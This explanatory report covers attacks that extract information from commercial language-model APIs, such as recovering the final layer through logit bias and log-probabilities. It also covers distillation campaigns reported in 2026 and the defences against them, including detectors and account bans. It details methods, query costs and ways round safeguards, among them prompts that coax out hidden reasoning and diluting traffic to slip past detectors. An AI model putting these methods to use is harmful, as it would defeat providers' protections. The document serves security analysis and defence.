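The changes OpenAI and Google made to their APIs after the 2024 attack lowered part of the query baseline, by an amount that depends on which settings each provider removed. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several changes, most of which also restrict ordinary customers.

### The defences and what customers lose

The simplest defence is to remove the logit bias, because an attacker can then no longer push unlikely tokens into the short list of reported log-probabilities. Customers would lose one way to enforce a fixed output format or imitate fine-tuning. A provider could instead offer a block-list, which lets customers forbid tokens but not promote them.

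A milder option is to accept a logit bias or return log-probabilities, but never both in the same request. Attackers could still carry on but would pay more, since Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both features made their attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with the echo setting, a combination that had given them log-probabilities for the prompt's own tokens.

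A provider could also add random noise to the logits. With enough noise, the singular values no longer drop sharply at the hidden dimension, but the log-probabilities also become less accurate for every user. If the noise differed on every call, an attacker could reduce it tenfold by averaging 100 repetitions of the same query.

A rate limit can stop an attacker from collecting enough logits to measure the model's width. Measuring a width of $h$ takes at least $h$ logits for each prompt. If a provider allowed 800 biased queries per prompt, and each revealed five logits, an attacker could collect at most 4,000, too few to measure a width of 4,096. But a limit based on the model's true width would reveal that width. The provider would also have to track every customer's queries and pool them across accounts, since one attacker can open many, and Carlini and colleagues warned that such a pool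 creates privacy risks. Ordinary abuse detection avoids a fixed limit, but Carlini and colleagues noted that attackers have often defeated detectors built for similar attacks.

The last group of defences changes the model. The attack works only because the hidden dimension is smaller than the vocabulary, so a developer could insert a layer wider than the vocabulary and a nonlinear function just before the logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would have more than 10 billion weights, exceeding the total in a seven-billion-parameter model.

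An easier defense is to disguise the width. The developer adds extra columns to $W$ and feeds them random numbers, keeping their effect small enough to leave the output nearly unchanged but large enough to look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Customers would hardly notice the change, but an attacker would still learn an upper limit on the width.

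### Extraction without log-probabilities

A customer who can still set a logit bias can measure logits by observing which token the model outputs, even if the API hides the log-probabilities that the original attack uses to recover them.

On the Dallas prompt, "Austin" had a logit of 12 and "turnip" a logit of −8. Suppose the model always picks its highest-scoring token. The customer adds 50 to the logit for "turnip" and gets "turnip", then adds 10 instead and gets "Austin". The answer must change somewhere between 10 and 50, so the customer tries 30, and each further query halves the remaining range. The answer changes at 20, the difference between the two logits. Starting from a range of 100, ten queries locate this point to within about 0.1.

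In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering all 100,000 logits by this method, to a precision of one millionth, would take 800,000 calls. That seems too low, because it allows only eight calls per token. Narrowing a range of 100 to one millionth takes 27 halvings, each requiring a call, or about 2.7 million calls for all the logits.

An attacker can save queries by biasing several tokens at once. If the attacker adds 6 to the logits of both "Sacramento" and "Houston" and the model answers "Sacramento", the answer shows that Sacramento's original logit is higher than Houston's and less than 6 below Austin's. The best method of this kind recovered logits to 18 bits of precision using 3.7 queries per logit. Carlini and colleagues calculated that this was within a factor of two of the theoretical optimum.

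They also tested an API that reports only the top token's log-probability and allows a bias of either 0 or −1. Lowering Sacramento's logit by 1 raises Austin's probability from 97.56% to 98.67%, because all the probabilities must still add up to one. If $y$ and $y'$ are the top token's log-probabilities before and after the change, the other token's probability is

$$p = \frac{e^{\,y - y'} - 1}{1/e - 1},$$

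which correctly gives 1.79% for Sacramento. For "turnip" the same change would move Austin's log-probability by only about one billionth, and rounding would probably hide it. This helps explain why the method was so imprecise.

| What the customer can use | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Calls for a width of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and top five log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 | 4.2 million |
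| Bias of 0 or −1 and top log-probability | 6.1 | 1.0 | 16.8 million |
| Bias only, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | 168 million |
| Bias only, several tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 | 62 million |

Carlini and colleagues measured the values in the first two columns of figures. The last column is the number of queries per logit multiplied by the 4,096 × 4,096 logits an attacker would need, assuming the precision is good enough. At 100 queries a second, the 62 million calls would take about a week, compared with half a day when log-probabilities are available. Carlini and colleagues used log-probabilities to attack OpenAI's production models, so they did not show the slower method working on one from start to finish. Still, hiding log-probabilities while keeping the logit bias only makes the attack slower and more expensive.

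### Token rankings and output signatures

If an API replaces logit bias with a block-list, customers can suppress tokens but not boost them, which rules out this kind of search. Carlini and colleagues expected a block-list to prevent their attack. However, in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) pointed out that bans reveal the order of the tokens. The customer asks for the next token, bans it, asks again with the same prompt, and continues down the ranking.

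The order of the logits contains much less information than their values, but the final layer still restricts it. In the invented four-token model with a hidden dimension of two, the first token's logit is always the average of the second's and the fourth's. The first token therefore always ranks between those two, and only 8 of the 24 possible orders can occur. Larger models can produce a far smaller share of the possible orders. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a hidden dimension of $h$, the number of orders a model can produce grows no faster than about $V^{2h}$, while the number of possible orders is $V!$.

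The attacker can recover the layer by replacing each logit with the token's rank, subtracting the average rank, and applying the singular value decomposition as before. This works because tokens whose logits rise and fall together also tend to move together in the ranking. The proof assumes that the hidden vectors follow a Gaussian distribution and that every token's logit varies by the same amount across prompts. Finlayson and colleagues checked both assumptions on real data and found that the equal-variation assumption held well, but the hidden vectors were only roughly Gaussian.

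They still recovered an approximate final layer for Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and the singular values again dropped after the true width. This would be slow for an attacker who can only ban tokens. One of their tests used 65,536 complete rankings, which would take about 3.3 billion calls at one token per call.

A provider can also block the attack by revealing only the top of each ranking. For Pythia-70M, the recovered layer matched the true layer better than that of a sister model trained on similar data only once the ranking covered roughly the top 16,000 tokens. In early 2024, OpenAI limited each request to 300 biased tokens, so an attacker who relied on banning tokens would have fallen well short of 16,000.

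Shorter rankings can still identify a model. After one training step that changed no weight by more than 0.000122, Pythia-70M could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings tested. A customer with rankings from a closed model's API could test a claim that published weights belong to that model. Finlayson and colleagues proved that finding another matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is at least NP-hard in the worst case, but they note that nobody knows how hard typical cases are.

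Their earlier signature, based on the ellipsoid that a model's logits lie on, has a weaker guarantee. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that collecting enough outputs to forge it would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the queries would cost over $16 million and the calculation would take thousands of years. They suggested that a developer could give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether the developer's model had produced a harmful output. The third party would need complete lists of log-probabilities to do this.

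A signature does little to help a rival copy a model, because it identifies the model without reproducing what it does. A developer could use one to let outsiders verify its model without exposing the final layer. For Pythia-70M, rankings of between about 370 and 16,000 tokens would allow verification while keeping the layer hidden. In a single test on Olmo 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it took a ranking of 2,481 tokens to distinguish the base version from the version trained to follow instructions. An API that shows only the top 20 tokens therefore protects the layer from this attack but reveals too little to verify the signature.

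### What a list of the top K tokens leaves unknown

A provider might offer no logit bias or token bans and show scores for only the $K$ most likely tokens. For this case, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much a customer still does not know about the next-token probabilities at a single position. They did this by asking which complete sets of probabilities could have produced the visible scores.

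The answer depends on the kind of score. If the API returns unnormalised scores, such as raw logits, the customer knows only that no hidden token scores higher than the lowest visible one. At one extreme, the hidden tokens could have no probability at all. At the other, they could all tie with the lowest visible token. Nie and colleagues measured the gap between these extremes by total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any set of tokens. They proved that no two distributions consistent with the visible scores can differ by more than

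$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}},$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $\tau$ is the lowest visible score and $Z_A$ is the sum of $e^{z}$ over the visible scores $z$.

In the three-token example, if the customer sees the logits of Austin (12) and Sacramento (8) but not Houston's, $U_K$ is only 0.018. With 1,000 hidden tokens instead of one, $U_K$ would be 0.95, although the visible logits are the same. Those logits don't rule out that every hidden token is as likely as Sacramento, in which case the thousand together would be far more likely than Austin.

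Log-probabilities do rule it out, because they are normalised. The customer can subtract the sum of the visible probabilities from one. Austin and Sacramento together have 99.3%, so Houston must have the remaining 0.7%. With many hidden tokens, the customer would know only their combined probability, and the ambiguity normally equals that amount.

Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on Qwen3-0.6B, an open model they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. With the top 20 of the model's 151,936 tokens visible, $U_K$ averaged 0.908 for unnormalised scores and the hidden probability averaged 0.176 over 3,200 positions.

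The 0.908 is how much two distributions could differ while producing the same 20 raw scores. It does not mean that 91% of the probability was hidden, because the 20 visible tokens held about 82% of it on average. Many production APIs return log-probabilities, which would show a customer that share, so the 0.176 is usually the better guide to what they hide.

Showing more tokens reduces the first figure only slowly, from 0.984 for the top 5 tokens to 0.809 for the top 100, because more than 150,000 tokens are still hidden even then. At $K = 20$, the safest single guess for an attacker who sees only raw scores is a compromise between the two extremes that assigns the hidden tokens about 42% of the probability. The worst-case error is then at least 0.538 nats per token in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

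A rival can reduce the ambiguity if it knows which open model the closed one was fine-tuned from. If fine-tuning had raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the ambiguity would fall from 0.908 to 0.492. But fine-tuning often changes logits by more than that. Nie and colleagues also tried a limit of 5, which reduced the ambiguity only to 0.752, and fine-tuning still exceeded that limit at 21% of positions in their own model.

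These limits apply to one position at a time. They no longer hold if the provider offers a logit bias that affects the reported scores, because the customer can then choose which tokens' scores to see. They may also weaken when an attacker combines many positions. Someone who recovered the final layer before the provider restricted its API could work out a complete list of log-probabilities from about $h$ of them, as long as the layer had not changed since. For a width of 4,096, 20 log-probabilities would be far too few. Hiding scores also does not protect a model's abilities, which Nie and colleagues could still copy from its written answers.

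### Learning a whole model from its logits

The attacks on the final layer work because each list of logits depends on only $h$ numbers. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a related pattern across longer stretches of text. They built a matrix with a row for each opening text and a column for each pair of continuation and possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening followed by the continuation.

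The final layer limits the rank of this matrix to $h$ for any one continuation. With 1,000 continuations, the rank could in principle reach $1{,}000h$. But in a wide range of modern models, a matrix of much lower rank approximates the full matrix well. Golowich and colleagues generated a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

If the pattern were exact, a simple system could replace the entire model. It would summarize the text so far in a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the rank, and update it with one matrix per token:

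$$x_t = A_{y_t}\, x_{t-1}, \qquad \text{logits for the next token} = B\, x_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the latest token, and $A$ and $B$ can also vary with position in the text. An attacker who learned these matrices would have a copy of the model's behaviour, not just its last layer. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that an attacker can learn a close approximation using queries and computation that grow only polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length.

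The proof assumes the attacker can submit any sequence of tokens and receive log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues write that many APIs support such queries, but according to Nie and colleagues, production APIs typically return only the top few log-probabilities, such as 5 or 20. An attacker could reconstruct each complete list using a suitable logit bias, but this would take thousands of extra calls.

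The theorem also requires the approximation error to shrink as $1/d^{C}$ for some large constant $C$, which is much faster than it shrinks in real models. When Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo2-1b, an open model with about one billion parameters, it shrank as roughly $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times higher.

A simplified version of the algorithm also produced a rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences, such as "he still soundly looked down the newspaper". The theory suggests that attackers could eventually use complete logits to recover much more than the final layer, but it does not yet provide a practical way to copy a commercial model.

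### Estimating size from other signals

A rival that receives only text can still look for clues to a model's size. Carlini and colleagues mention two earlier approaches. In 2021, Gao estimated model sizes by comparing benchmark scores with those of models whose sizes had been published. These comparisons go out of date as training methods improve and newer small models match older large ones. In 2020, Wei and colleagues recovered the sizes of a network's hidden layers by observing how a graphics processor switched between tasks. Their attacker had to run programs on the same server as the model, which an API customer cannot do.

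Generation speed gives a clue to a model's parameter count because the model has to read its active weights from memory to generate each token. Suppose a customer measures 100 tokens a second, and each of the provider's chips can read 3 trillion bytes a second. One chip could then read at most 30 billion bytes per token, enough for 15 billion parameters stored in 16 bits or 60 billion stored in 4 bits. Eight chips could read 480 billion 4-bit parameters. The customer sees neither the storage format nor the number of chips, so the upper limit could be anywhere between 15 and 480 billion. Some systems also produce several tokens per read, which makes even that range unreliable. For a mixture-of-experts model, speed helps estimate only the parameters that are active for each token.

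Price is harder to interpret because it also reflects the provider's profit margin and pricing strategy. *Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's API documentation, lists several service tiers, including a flexible tier, a fast mode, and a default with standard pricing and performance. A rival would at least have to compare models within the same tier.

A rival could use a factual recall test to estimate a closed model's size by asking it thousands of questions about obscure facts and comparing its score with those of open models of known size. This relies on larger models recalling more of these facts. But the score also depends on each model's training data and how long it was trained, and the rival would have to exclude answers found through web search.

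Testing the method on models of known size can give an error range for any of these estimates. That range applies to a closed model only if its developer trained and served it in a similar way to the test models.

### API settings in late 2026

OpenAI's documentation of 26 November 2026 still describes both settings that the 2024 attack used. Customers can set a logit bias between −100 and 100 and request log-probabilities for up to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, compared with five in early 2024. The evidence for Google and Anthropic is older and comes from outside researchers.

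| Provider | Log-probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 tokens per position, depending on the model (OpenAI, November 2026) | −100 to 100, depending on the model (OpenAI, November 2026) |
| Google | Available in early 2024 (Carlini and colleagues); not available by October 2025 (Finlayson and colleagues) | Available in early 2024; API later changed to hinder the attack (Carlini and colleagues) |
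| Anthropic | Not available in October 2025 (Finlayson and colleagues) | Unconfirmed for late 2026 |

The October 2025 entries are based on a single passing remark by Finlayson and colleagues that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to give access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. They did not present a survey of each company's products, so the remark is weak evidence about 2025 and even weaker evidence about late 2026.

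The OpenAI entries do not show that the original attack still works either, because OpenAI's documentation does not specify whether the reported log-probabilities include the effect of the bias. If they do, and both settings work together, the attack would take fewer calls than in 2024, because a list of 20 would reveal 19 new logits per call instead of four. If the log-probabilities exclude the bias, the customer could still use a bias of 100 to force the model to output a chosen token and then read that token's log-probability. This would yield one logit per call, so measuring a width of 4,096 would take about 16.8 million calls.

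According to the documentation, models also differ in which settings they support, particularly newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A separate guide covers the exceptions. Reasoning probably makes the attack harder even where the settings are available, because the attacker needs thousands of measurements of the same hidden vector, and the vector changes if the intermediate text changes between calls. Customers can turn reasoning off in some models, which would remove this obstacle.

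Temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common, might also reveal logits. Carlini and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. At the normal temperature of 1, "turnip" would appear about once in 500 million answers to the Dallas prompt. At 2, the highest value OpenAI lists, it would appear about once in 27,000. A customer could count how often "turnip" appears and estimate its logit without log-probabilities or logit bias, but far less efficiently than with the other methods.

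An estimate of the query baseline therefore needs a date, a provider and a level of access. For a model with a width of 4,096, disclosing the width would save a rival about 4 million calls under OpenAI's early 2024 settings, or about 62 million if the API offered a logit bias without log-probabilities. If the API returned only text, the rival might have no practical way to find the exact width without the disclosure.

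What a rival can extract also depends on the model, because providers retire old ones. In a version of the same page from 9 November 2026, OpenAI listed 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. After a shutdown, nobody can query the model through OpenAI's API, so a rival can use only outputs that it or others have already collected.

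## Copying a model's abilities from its outputs

A rival that wants to sell a competing service has little use for a stolen final layer, which does nothing without the rest of the model. The model's answers are much more useful to it because they contain finished work, such as a corrected program or a solved equation. Training another model on these answers (distillation) needs no log-probabilities or logit bias, so it still works on an API that returns only text.

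Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling someone else's model is not illegal in itself, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models.

### Answers, reasoning and grades

Suppose the rival wants its own model, the student, to solve school mathematics problems. It asks the closed model, the teacher, how much twelve pens cost if three cost $2. In the simplest case, the rival keeps only the answer, $8, and adds it to a training set with the question. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make "$8" more probable after that question. With thousands of varied examples, the student should also improve on questions that are not in the training set.

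According to The Straits Times, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A team can reuse such a set without going back to OpenAI. A former Alibaba engineer said this attracts developers who are short of computing power, because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

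An answer alone teaches a student model little about how to solve the problem. A reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, divides the problem into steps. If three pens cost $2, a model asked the price of twelve might write that twelve pens make four groups of three, and then that four times $2 is $8. Each step is easier to predict from the one before than the answer is from the question. Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

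Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try to protect these traces, but a rival can ask the model for a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't describe how Claude reached the answer. For example, Haiku's claim that it adds by the schoolbook method was false, but a student model could still learn addition from its explanation.

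The teacher can also act as a grader for reinforcement learning. The student writes several attempts at a problem, the teacher scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A short program can check an arithmetic answer, but scoring an essay takes judgement, which the rival can buy by querying the teacher. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in this way to grade answers against written criteria. A student trained like this learns from its own attempts rather than the teacher's wording, so it could become more accurate without gaining as much fidelity to the teacher.

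The rival also needs good questions. It can ask the teacher to invent them, and Anthropic lists generating tens of thousands of unique tasks among distillers' goals. It can also take questions from its own customers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), which covers a later Anthropic report, relays the claim that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded about 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude over ten days and showed those users Claude's replies. If the claim is true, Moonshot obtained realistic questions along with the answers.

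### A controlled comparison

Outsiders cannot tell from accusations against companies how much a student model gains from each kind of access, because they cannot see what else went into its training. In May 2026, Nie and colleagues measured these gains directly on a small scale. Their preprint also contains the calculations about hidden scores.

The teacher was their fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. They had trained it on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions, which raised its accuracy on 500 test problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. Each student started from the original Qwen3-0.6B and was meant to gain the same 40.6 points by copying the teacher.

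The first student saw the teacher's scores for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position in the GSM8K prompts, and learned to match them. The second did the same with the scores for the whole vocabulary. The third saw no scores and trained on 2,000 worked solutions that the teacher had written. For each student, the share of the gain it recovered is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{teacher's accuracy} - \text{original accuracy}}.$$

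The third student reached 43.0%, so its share is (43.0 − 4.0) / 40.6, or 96%.

| What the student trained on | Share of the gain | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no teacher | 8% | 7.4% |
| Top 20 scores on the problems | 12% | 8.8% |
| All scores on the problems | 56% | 26.9% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 96% | 43.0% |
| Written solutions plus scores | 103% | 45.7% |

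These are averages over three training runs. The first row is a control trained on Wikipedia text without the teacher. The student with the top 20 scores beat the control by 1.4 points, or seven questions out of 500, and its results varied by about that much between runs. So the 12% is barely distinguishable from learning nothing from the teacher. The 103% does not show that a student outperformed its teacher, since that difference is also within the variation between runs.

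The students trained on scores received the teacher's scores for the problems but none of its solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that text carries more information than scores. A customer who can read the scores for one token, add that token to the text and query again can obtain a whole solution from the teacher. Nie and colleagues treat such access as equivalent to receiving the text. The low figure for the top 20 scores is therefore no reassurance to a provider whose API also returns written answers, as ordinary APIs do.

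The experiment also shows that a student can closely match its teacher's predictions and still be poor at mathematics. One student learned from all the teacher's scores on Wikipedia text and came to predict such text almost exactly as the teacher did, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.032, compared with 1.037 for the control. It solved only 10.2% of the mathematics problems. The student trained on written solutions solved 43.0%, although its divergence was much worse, at 0.48. A developer that measured leakage by agreement on everyday text would have ranked these two students in the wrong order.

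The gaps between kinds of access also depend on the task. In a smaller test on programming problems, the teacher's accuracy had improved from 2.0% to 29.0%. Hiding all but the top 20 scores made no visible difference, as the student with the top 20 recovered 46% of the gain and the student with all scores recovered 44%, leaving both at about 14% accuracy. The student with written programs matched the teacher.

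Nie and colleagues gave the attacker favourable conditions. The student and teacher were the same size and started from the same weights, whereas a rival copying a commercial model would have to start from its own weights. When the teacher had 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 0.6 billion, the students with partial scores no longer matched the teacher's predictions better than a control did. They did not test how much mathematical ability would transfer between models of different sizes or families.

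The rival could also have learned this skill without a teacher, because GSM8K's worked solutions are public and the teacher itself learned by training on them. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The scoring program looked for a marked answer or, if there was none, took the last number in the output, so an untrained model that solved a problem and then kept writing could be marked wrong. The 96% result shows that a few thousand written solutions can transfer a narrow skill between twin models, which is much less than copying the broad abilities of a commercial model.

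### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its reply.

| Laboratory | Exchanges claimed by Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
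| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Anthropic says the laboratories went through proxy services that buy access and resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. A regional ban therefore makes it harder for a determined rival to get query access but does not prevent it.

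Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It said it had matched some of Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release. These claims come from a competitor with an interest in the matter, since Anthropic used the same post to argue for controls on chip exports to China.

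The numbers grew over the year. Infobae reports that in September Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba. These peaked at nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot, 12.1 million to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Zhipu (Z.AI). Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning before its final answer.

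OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. According to *OpenAI заявила, что поймала китайский стартап Moonshot AI на дистилляции скрытых рассуждений* (2026), OpenAI said that over 4,000 accounts had sent 16,000 requests for protected reasoning in two days, only about four per account. It attributed a central cluster of the requests to people affiliated with Moonshot, but was not sure that a single actor was responsible for all of them. OpenAI said it had suppressed the campaign by 28 July.

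### How much the data contributed

Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October. Chinese officials who met their American counterparts in July defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific commitments.

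Much of the early Western reaction was unsympathetic for a different reason. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The criticism of Anthropic's consistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

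The bigger disagreement is over how much the data helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The American government's own statements have not been entirely consistent. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that the White House's science adviser said in April that the copies do not replicate the full capabilities of the originals. In September, three American security agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development.

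The NSA, CISA and FBI made that claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which contains at least one clear error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The error doesn't refute the wider accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details of which data went into which model.

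The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much ability was copied. DeepSeek's 150,000 is far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million, but far more than the 5,000 answers from which the Shanghai researchers built their training set or the 2,000 that Nie and colleagues' student model needed. A small, well-chosen set can matter more than a huge, repetitive one. Only the accused companies could test the effect directly, by training the same model with and without the harvested data.

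The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November, says that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. An anonymous source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, the delay is some indirect evidence that Z.AI valued the data enough to wait for it. But distillation was evidently not its only way to make progress. The same report says Z.AI had just released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size of GLM-5.5. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of two to three trillion parameters.

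### Government responses

The White House responded on 23 April 2026 with NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies. It accused foreign entities based mainly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) to extract capabilities from American models. The memorandum names no companies (Defense One, 2026). The White House also promised wider information sharing between developers, help with detection, and work with industry on holding those responsible to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

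A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations, would be options. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation.

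Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American laboratories are treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft and a threat to national security.

The strongest measure so far is a Commerce Department rule on chips that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Guidance issued on 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation hurt sooner, because they affect the refinement of existing models, while the chip rule threatens the large training runs behind new flagship models. A rival needs a capable model of its own before collected answers are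 of much use.

### How detection changes the price

A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete and transparent reasoning. Any company might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, built a detector that looks for this kind of pattern. It turns every query into a vector that represents its meaning, and compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with batches of known ordinary traffic. If $X$ is an ordinary batch, $Y$ is the incoming one and $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries, the score is

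$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y).$$

In ordinary traffic, queries from two different batches are about as similar as queries from the same batch, so the score is close to zero. If the incoming queries are all variations on one prompt, their similarity to one another might be 0.7, compared with 0.3 within ordinary traffic and 0.2 between the two batches, which gives a score of 0.7 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The detector raises an alarm when the score is higher than comparisons between ordinary batches normally produce, so the provider can set it up without examples of attacks.

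Across 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, the detector flagged every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries and 0.3% of the harmless batches. It caught 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries came from attackers, but only 59% when the share was a twentieth, or 75 of 1,500 queries. A proxy service that mixes distillation queries with real customers' requests already dilutes the attack in this way.

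The attacks in these tests came from academic papers, and many used encyclopedia text or medical questions. Distillers who ask for ordinary programming help might be harder to distinguish from a coding assistant's usual customers. A rival copying one narrow skill could also collect its data before anyone had investigated the alarm, since the 2,000 solutions needed to train Nie and colleagues' student model would fill less than one and a half batches.

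For broad abilities, detection works mostly by raising costs. Let $t$ be the price of the tokens in one request, $a$ the cost of setting up an account, $n$ the number of requests the account makes before a ban, and $s$ the share of requests that yield usable data. If the provider charges for blocked requests, each usable exchange costs

$$c = \frac{t + a/n}{s}.$$

This example uses invented figures of 2 cents for $t$ and $5 for $a$. If accounts last for 10,000 requests and every reply is usable, an exchange costs 2.05 cents, and 16 million of them cost about $330,000. If accounts are banned after 50 requests, an exchange costs 12 cents and the total rises to $1.9 million. If the provider also blocks nine requests in ten, the total is $19 million. A large company might still pay that, but a small one probably would not.

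Anthropic has made changes of all these kinds. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. It stops customers from editing the conversation history in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning, and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract that reasoning. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence suggesting that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99% less data.

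The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as giving the same reduction for one kind of data, saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Final answers must remain available because customers pay for them. The estimate presumably also leaves out any campaign Anthropic has not noticed. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the estimate rests on internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold.

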